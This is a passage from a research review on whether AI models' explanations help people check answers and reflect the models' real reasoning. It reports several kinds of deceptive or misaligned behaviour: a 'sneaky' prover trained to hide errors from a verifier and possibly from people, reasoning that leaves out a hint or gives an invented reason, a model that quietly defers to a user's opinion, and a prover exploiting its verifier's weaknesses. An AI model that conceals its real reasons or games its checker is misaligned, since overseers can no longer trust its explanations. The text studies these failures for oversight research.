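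People might respond differently from model readers, since in the study by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, setting the steps out separately helped students find errors. A model reader takes in the whole text at once and probably needs that help less, so model readers are a poor substitute for people in tests of layout.

Hedging didn't help much either. Zhu and colleagues estimated each model's confidence in its answers and rewrote the explanations for the least confident ones to sound uncertain. The best result usually came from rewriting all of the explanations or none, and the gains were mostly below 0.02. Rewriting only some should have worked best if low confidence reliably marked wrong answers, but often it didn't. Steyvers and colleagues had better results with people when they matched explanations to the model's confidence.

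Two other methods worked better because they used outside information. The first, reflect-and-rephrase, compares a solution with others to the same problem and rewrites its explanation to point out doubtful steps, without changing the answer. For example, if one solution to the bathroom-tile problem converts 60 inches to 6 feet and the others convert it to 5 feet, the new explanation would describe that conversion as uncertain.

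The second method, oracle-rephrase, splits an explanation into claims and has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each one. The rewritten explanation has a note next to each claim that the stronger model judged false or could not verify. In the mushroom example, there might be a note that moist air does not slow ageing at room temperature.

The table gives the range of changes in the balanced score across three small models.

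| | Competition mathematics | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of style | −0.017 to +0.030 | −0.080 to −0.015 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
| Comparison with other solutions | +0.024 to +0.061 | +0.027 to +0.083 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Outside fact-checking | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

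Comparing solutions helped in mathematics, where a disagreement between two calculations means at least one is wrong. It did not reliably help with factual questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because each factual claim needs checking separately.

The gains from fact-checking don't show that the explanations became easier to check, because when a stronger model marks a claim as false in a note, the reader can accept that without checking anything. The researchers did not test giving the reader only Claude's own answer to the question, which might have worked just as well. The notes would also mislead the reader whenever Claude was wrong.

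### Physics solutions with natural errors

A reader can catch a wrong answer without following the argument, for example by already knowing the right answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested the ability to catch wrong answers separately from the ability to follow the argument. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The researchers planted no errors. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but a false step.

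Experts often disagreed about where an argument first went wrong. In a pilot study, six annotators independently judged the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0 percent of the time on whether the answer was right and 85.9 percent on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43.4 percent on which step was the first false one. Counting choices one step apart as agreement raised the last figure to 64.3 percent. The annotators disagreed mainly about how to treat ideas that a solution tried and then dropped. Checking an argument therefore has no single agreed result, even among experts, and a test that requires readers to name the exact step will understate how often they noticed a real problem.

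For the main study, physicists reviewed 174 of the 237 solutions, and two models debated all of them. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. Eight other models read the solutions and reported whether each one contained an error.

Without the correct answer, these model readers averaged 63.7 percent accuracy at telling sound solutions from faulty ones, with both kinds weighted equally and chance at 50 percent. Scores ranged from 52.5 percent for the weakest reader to 84.4 percent for the strongest, Claude Fable 5. Giving the readers the correct answer raised the average to 79.6 percent.

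Almost all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share that readers flagged rose by 29.9 points. For the 24 solutions with right answers and false steps, the share changed by −8.3 points (95 percent confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). There was no evidence that knowing the answer helped readers find false steps in solutions that reached it, although the instructions warned them that a right answer can follow from a false step.

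The overall figure can be misleading. A program that never reads the reasoning and flags a solution only when its answer differs from the correct one would flag 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and none of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 88.8 percent, higher than the readers' average, even though it can't check an argument.

Most of the 24 errors did little harm. Eight were in ideas that the solution abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were mistakes in calculation or algebra that did not affect the result. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. Part of the question for one of these was whether fitting a mute to the bridge of a violin raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The solution's answer, "down", was right, but the reason given was that the amplitude decreases. The study had too few cases like this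 to measure how well model readers would detect a seriously bad argument for a right answer.

### The swapped-answer test

The solutions with wrong answers might differ from the others in ways that affect how readers judge them. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution the same and changed only the answer that they told seven of the model readers was correct. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they supplied the solution's own answer. For 50 sound solutions, they supplied a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question.

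| Solutions | Change in what readers were told | Change in the share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | From the correct answer to the solution's own wrong answer | −65.9 points |
| Wrong answer | From no answer to the solution's own wrong answer | −38.9 points |
| Sound | From the correct answer to a different, wrong answer | +58.0 points |

Yeadon and colleagues found that models missed errors they could otherwise find when they were given a solution's wrong final answer as the correct one. In 177 cases, a model had identified the exact false step without being given an answer. The model accepted the solution in 98 of those cases when given the matching wrong answer, compared with 2 when given the correct answer. Stronger models were no less susceptible. The share of flawed solutions that Fable 5 flagged fell from 83.3 percent with no answer to 19.2 percent with the matching wrong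 answer.

When the supplied answer conflicted with a sound solution, readers found fault with the reasoning. In 83 percent of the sound solutions they newly flagged, they blamed a middle step instead of the conclusion. Some of these steps may contain real errors that the reviewers had missed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

A reader can reasonably suspect a solution that contradicts an answer it has been told is correct, but researchers go wrong when they treat the resulting verdict as a judgment of the argument. The supplied answer may also be wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions closely and judged the official answer incorrect or physically flawed in 16. The experiment tested only models, but it raises a doubt about studies of people too. Wiegreffe and colleagues told their raters to treat the given answer as correct, which might have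 made them less likely to notice bad reasoning.

A bad argument can also lead model readers to wrong answers on questions they would have got right alone. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) gave models reasoning that another model had deliberately corrupted. The corrupted reasoning overturned, on average, 28 to 49 percent of the answers the readers had got right alone, depending on the collection. Larger readers were not reliably harder to mislead. The instructions told readers to use the reasoning provided, so the figures partly reflect instruction-following. The paper also reports "verifiability" of 80 to 97 percent, but this measures only how often the reader reached the writer's conclusion, right or wrong.

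### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also use model readers during training. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They hoped these solutions would also be easier for people to check.

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. Completeness requires the prover to give correct solutions and the verifier to accept them. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it. By definition, a wrong answer cannot pass a sound verifier, whereas it can still meet a demand for cited evidence. No language model can meet the soundness condition perfectly, so they settle for a verifier that usually accepts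 correct solutions and is hard to fool with a limited amount of training.

The training repeats two steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all the earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.

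The sneaky solutions expose the verifier's weaknesses, so the next verifier can learn to resist them. Early sneaky solutions were often nonsense, but later ones could hide a single mistake in otherwise sensible work. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounded up to four gallons, or $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person owes $75.

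The game worked well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. The solutions became hard to read when the verifier was ten times smaller than the low end of that range, or as large as the prover.

### Results with human readers

Kirchner and colleagues tested the solutions on 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each one and made 15,983 judgments. The researchers balanced right and wrong solutions so that nobody could do well by accepting everything. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions.

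The game had the opposite effect. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the trained prover solved many more problems.

The evidence on soundness for people is much weaker. In a pilot study, ten people judged the sneaky solutions less accurately as the rounds went on, so solutions that fooled the verifier also seemed to fool people. But the participants saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the results. If the effect is real, the training that makes an honest model easier to check also produces a model that is better at deceiving people.

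The method also depends on knowing the right answers. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, and its accuracy fell below 20 percent. Repeating this process made the verifier harder to fool, but people's judgments in the same ten-person pilot did not improve significantly. Known answers are easy to get for school mathematics, the only subject the study tested, but not for many questions that overseers face.

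### Separating solving from explaining

Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the original study's accuracy at about 60 percent for the prover trained in the game and 80 percent for the one trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a clear justification.

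Kim and Lee first trained a solver to get correct answers, then left it unchanged and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions for a small verifier. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only on correct answers | 57.0% |
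| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8 percent of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game may exaggerate the benefit, because Kim and Lee's single model could not reason before writing its proof. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

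Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but the style changes in Zhu and colleagues' study show that this does not necessarily help a reader find mistakes. Kim and Lee also call a translator faithful if its answer matches the solver's, but a translator can give the same answer without giving the solver's reasons.

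The solver was still wrong 43 percent of the time. When it is wrong, the rules of Kim and Lee's game require the translator to argue convincingly for the wrong answer and the verifier to reject it. Without a reliable verifier, a person who received the translation would have only a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

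## Tests of whether the stated reason produced the answer

The translator in Kim and Lee's game argues for an answer that another model found, and readers can't tell from its text whether the argument matches the solver's reasons. The same problem arises when a model explains its own answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how other researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined memorized patterns, such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, with other features for addition. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the digits and carried the one.

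That explanation describes a valid method, adds something that is in neither the question nor the answer, and lets a reader check the sum. Its only fault is that it doesn't describe what the model did. A different model might add digit by digit and write an identical explanation. Any criterion based only on the text must give both explanations the same score, so readers cannot use it to tell which one is faithful.

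Readers can sometimes tell from the text alone that an explanation is unfaithful. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and gets the right perimeter. The 13 must have come from a calculation that the written steps leave out. When the text contains no such slip, testing the explanation means changing the question or the reasoning and seeing what the model does.

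### The hint test

The most common test of this kind adds a misleading hint to a question:

1. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The researcher asks again with a hint that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else changed.
4. The researcher checks whether the explanation mentions the hint.

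Suppose a model answers "refrigerator" to the question about mushrooms. The researcher adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is a damp cupboard" to the question, and the model now answers "a damp cupboard", giving the reason that mushrooms need moist air. The explanation leaves out the professor's opinion, which changed the answer. Models can also change their answers at random, so the researcher has to turn off the randomness or ask both versions of the question several times.

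Turpin, Michael and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version of their test, they gave models example questions whose correct answers all had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question without mentioning the pattern in their explanations. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a suite of tasks.

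Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on newer models trained to write long reasoning traces. It used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the traces that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it.

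Young extended this work to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The tests used 498 exam and science questions and six kinds of hint. One hint gave a professor's opinion, and another gave an answer the user claimed to have found through unauthorized access to the answer key. In a second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer and searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

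| | Visible answer mentions the hint | Visible answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of these cases, the trace mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, so someone who read only the answer would have missed it. In almost 12 percent, neither mentioned it. The share of cases in which only the trace mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

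Many of the visible answers contained no explanation. In the models with the largest gaps, a long trace usually ended in a single-letter answer. This is the main reason GPT-OSS-120B did not mention a hint in any of its 819 visible answers. A single-letter answer hides the hint, but it doesn't give a false reason, and an overseer can at least see that the explanation is missing.

A trace can also mention a hint and then argue as if it had made no difference. Young counted a text as mentioning the hint if it contained any listed word, such as "professor" for one hint or "pattern", "source" or "consistent" for others. A trace of several thousand words could easily contain some of these for unrelated reasons. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 97.6 percent of cases had a listed word in the trace, the answer or both. In *Lie to Me*, a model judge read the traces from nearly the same set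 of cases and found that only 53.9 percent acknowledged the professor's influence.

The 10,506 cases may also include some ordinary mistakes. The second paper's definition requires the model to give the hinted wrong answer, but doesn't require that it would have answered differently without the hint. If the model would have made the same mistake anyway, the hint had no influence for it to report.

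An invented reason is more dangerous to an overseer than an answer letter with no reason. One question was about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, and the hint pointed to the answer that these patients are less likely to get mineral crusts on the catheter. DeepSeek-R1's trace included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different answer. But its visible answer gave a reason that was not in the trace, which was that diabetics' urine is more dilute and so has a lower concentration of the minerals that form crusts. This reason adds new information, supports the answer and gives a mechanism, so it would do well on several of the usual criteria.

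Whether a model mentions a hint depends on the kind of hint as well as the model. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A high rate for one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence that a model will acknowledge other influences, especially ones nobody has thought to test.

### Omission and unfaithfulness

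When an explanation fails the hint test, it has left out something that affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text leaves out most of what happens inside a model. The professor's opinion might have led the model to reason about moisture, and that reasoning might have led it to choose the cupboard. The stated reason would then have helped produce the answer, even though the explanation left out the professor's opinion.

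Zaman and Srivastava tested this by separating two ways in which a hint can make the hinted answer more probable. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint. Let *c* be the reasoning that the model wrote without the hint, and *c*ₕ the reasoning it wrote with it. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

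indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

with both averaged over many questions. The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect comes from leaving out the hint but giving the model the reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence. Suppose the probability of "a damp cupboard" is 0.10 with the original question and reasoning, 0.30 when only the hint is added, and 0.45 when only the reasoning is replaced. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35.

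With the professor hint, the indirect effect was positive for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The result was less consistent for Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model. Its reasoning made the hinted answer less probable when the hint was in the question's metadata.

This is good evidence that the reasoning often contributes to the answer, but it should not reassure an overseer much. If an argument about moist air can move a model that hasn't seen the hint towards the wrong answer, it may also persuade a reviewer who doesn't know about the professor.

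The same paper reports that models often mention a hint if they get enough attempts. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90 percent of questions. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that explanations that left out the hint were incomplete. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13.4 percent of its attempts would reach the same figure, and a reviewer normally sees one attempt. More attempts also hardly increased the small models' chance of mentioning the hint when it was in the metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer. Only 36 percent of the mentions reported by the model that judged the explanations were real, and more attempts give it more chances to report a false one.

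### The prediction test

Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests become less informative as models learn to ignore the hints. They also point out that Anthropic, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, said it had no viable dedicated test for faithful reasoning. They prefer a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. If an explanation gives the model's real reasons for an answer, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability.

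Normalized simulatability gain, the automatic score described earlier, comes from this test. Mayne and colleagues calculated it using five AI models as readers and pairs of real records, such as those of two heart patients or two employees, that differed in at most two features. The explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. On average, they produced 42.8 percent of the possible improvement for questions about diabetes, but only 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

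A plausible explanation might help a reader predict a model's answers even if it had nothing to do with how the model decided. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each kind of explanation achieved.

| Family of the tested model | Its own explanations | Another family's explanations |
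|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations did better than those from another family, and the differences are statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. That knowledge seems to add little, because another family's explanations produced 88 to 95 percent as much improvement. Most of the benefit therefore does not require a model to report information that only it has. The borrowed explanations could still be partly accurate, since two models that give the same answer may well have similar grounds for it.

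Despite these averages, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing them. The smallest models had the highest rates, and the leading models were mostly between 6 and 9 percent. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The first explanation looks reasonable by itself, and only the answer to the swapped dilemma shows that the principle did not decide the choice.

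Randomness in the models' answers explains some, but not most, of these failures. A reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved 77.8 percent of the possible improvement, while readers who had its explanations achieved 35.6 percent.

### Predictions by people

People seem to benefit less from explanations than the models that Mayne and colleagues used as readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after alterations such as replacing a word with a related one or adding a relevant fact. Participants first predicted from the original question and answer, then predicted again with GPT-4's explanation.

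| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The paper says that explanations consistently improved predictions, but for people the improvement was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more. People did best when the altered question depended on a criterion stated in the explanation. In other cases, the explanation misled them. One person abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which seemed to imply that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

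The model readers in the same study improved by about 15 to 31 points. Some of that improvement may come from guessing more often, since they could decline to make a prediction. On the questions that people also answered, the model reader made the same prediction as people only about 60 percent of the time. A score from model readers is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person understand the model.

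*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) found that people were very convinced by models' explanations, but that how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped people predict the model's answers. The paper also notes that people may ignore the explanation and predict an answer from their own knowledge, so a right prediction does not prove that the explanation helped. Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation reduces this problem.

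### Training models to report what influenced them

Developers can train a model to do well on the prediction test. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave a model questions with and without a hint. Another model read the reasoning for the hinted version and predicted the answer to the version without the hint. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence. Hase and Potts trained it on the rewrites that led to a correct prediction, and penalized it for reporting an influence the hint did not have.

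Before training, a reader of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on one dataset detected 12 percent of the cases where a hint had changed the answer. After training, the reader detected 87 percent, and wrongly reported an influence in fewer than 3 percent of the other cases. Asking a model to be faithful, or to reason for longer, helped much less.

One person asked whether she was wrong to eat the last donut after her husband said he was saving it, and added that she thought she wasn't. The model agreed with her both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning noted her opinion but then called the act minor, as if her opinion had not affected the answer. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to align with her view. The training was never meant to stop the model from deferring to her, but it let a reader see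 that the model had done so.

The training mostly taught models to report hints of this kind. It raised the accuracy of predictions on more general altered questions by only about 2 points. In two of the four collections, that gain came entirely from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning. Training on hints didn't improve results on general questions, and it worked poorly for hints *against* an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines detections and false alarms, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favor of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one.

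Ordinary training has no such goal. Developers often reward a reasoning model only for giving the correct answer, on the assumption that the model will learn to rely on its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures:

- Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off at each point, made the model answer immediately, and measured how far the probability of its final answer differed from the probability with the full trace. If the answer is already as likely at the start, the rest of the trace contributed nothing.
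- Sufficiency is whether the trace is enough to identify an answer. The researchers removed the answer from the trace and asked another model to work it out, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. In one task that involved rearranging a grid of numbers, the trace became a vague plan that never showed the intermediate grids.

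These results come from small models on puzzles that they can often solve without reasoning, so they may be weak evidence of how much a leading model relies on its trace for a hard problem. But they show that a rise in accuracy is not evidence that the reasoning caused it. The researchers fixed the problem by first training on a few good examples of reasoning, or by adding rewards for the two measures, which kept accuracy about the same.

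The sufficiency measure conflicts with the criterion against restating the input. A trace that uses the numbers in the question without repeating them could fail the sufficiency measure, because a reader without the question couldn't complete the calculation. An overseer usually has the question and would be better off without the repetition.

### Detecting a behavior and explaining it

A monitor, whether a person or a model, may detect bad behavior from an unfaithful reasoning trace or miss it in a faithful one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers should provide separate evidence that a trace is faithful and that a monitor can use it to detect bad behavior. Two experiments illustrate the argument.

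In the first, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with identifying a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This suggests that the stated reasoning had some connection to the computation, though the result was borderline (p = 0.051). Three OpenAI models also voted on whether the analyses were correct. They had the code, the trace and a reference answer, but their verdict exactly matched the human label only 42 percent of the time. Always answering "correct" would have scored 53 percent.

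The second experiment used hints from an authority. A monitor correctly identified the cases where a hint had changed the answer, but seven methods failed to find a compact mechanism inside the model that caused the change. A simple rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success is no evidence that the reasoning trace was faithful or even useful.

Neither experiment fully shows one property occurring without the other, because the first doesn't prove that the traces were faithful and the second doesn't prove that they were unfaithful, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The argument doesn't depend on these experiments, though, because a reader who predicts every bad answer from the wording of the question has detected the behavior without learning what caused it. Li and colleagues also warn that each step from internal computation to raw trace, summary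 and user-facing explanation can remove or distort information.

### The dispute over self-explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding how the model works. They disagree with Mayne and colleagues partly about the standard an explanation should meet. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if its reasoning is sound, its stated reasons affect the answer and it discloses every relevant cause. Jacovi and Goldberg's standard is less strict, because an explanation that gives the model's real reason is faithful even if the reason is bad, as with the damp cupboard. Mayne and colleagues' standard is weaker still, because an explanation meets it to the extent that it improves predictions.

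Barez and colleagues also argue from how language models are built. A model processes information along many paths at once, but its explanation is a single sequence of words, so it will often omit paths that affected the answer. In one of their examples, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. This shows that the model didn't need to write that step, but neither would a person who knew the answer by heart. The argument is weaker for problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps, because those steps help produce the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that whether this happens should be judged task by task. An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have helped produce that answer.

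Despite their titles, the two papers reach compatible practical conclusions. Mayne and colleagues show that explanations carry some information about a model on average, and warn that this may not be enough where safety is critical. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use written reasoning for communication, but advise against treating it as sufficient without further checks. The evidence supports both, because an auditor who reads hundreds of explanations can learn something about how a model tends to decide, while a reviewer with only one cannot tell whether it is among the 5 to 15 percent that would mislead every reader.

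Barez and colleagues also describe the view, close to Fok and Weld's, that an unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer. For example, a model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine that a doctor can verify.

### What a reviewer with one explanation can test

A reviewer who has only the text can look for contradictions but cannot run any of these tests. If the reviewer can also question the model, they can run small versions of two of them.

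| Test | What it requires | Can a reviewer run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a suspected hint and ask again | Access to the model and the original question | Yes, if the reviewer can guess the hint |
| Predict answers to altered questions | Access to the model | Yes, for a few questions |
| Measure how often a model mentions hints | Hundreds of questions and a reliable way to judge mentions | Rarely |
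| Cut off or replace the reasoning | Control over the raw trace | Only with some models, mainly open-weight ones |
| Change activity inside the model | The model's weights and specialist skills | No, in most cases |

Removing a hint is easiest when the reviewer supplied it. Someone who wrote "I think this contract is safe to sign, do you agree?" can start a new conversation and ask the question without the opinion. In the original conversation, the model might repeat its earlier answer to stay consistent. If the answer changes each time the reviewer leaves the opinion out, the opinion probably influenced the original answer, whatever reasons the model gave.

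In the prediction test, the reviewer changes a part of the question that is decisive according to the explanation, or a part that the explanation implies is irrelevant, and predicts the model's answer before asking the altered question. If the same prediction fails repeatedly, that is strong evidence that the explanation left out something important. Successful predictions are weaker evidence that it left nothing important out. If an explanation led to wrong predictions for one altered question in ten, a reviewer who tried ten would still have a 35 percent chance of seeing no failure.

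The clerk who saw only correct rejections of unsigned forms could resubmit one under another district's name, but only if the clerk already suspected that the district mattered. Changing the applicant's name or the date would not reveal the district's effect, and the explanation would seem to have passed the test.
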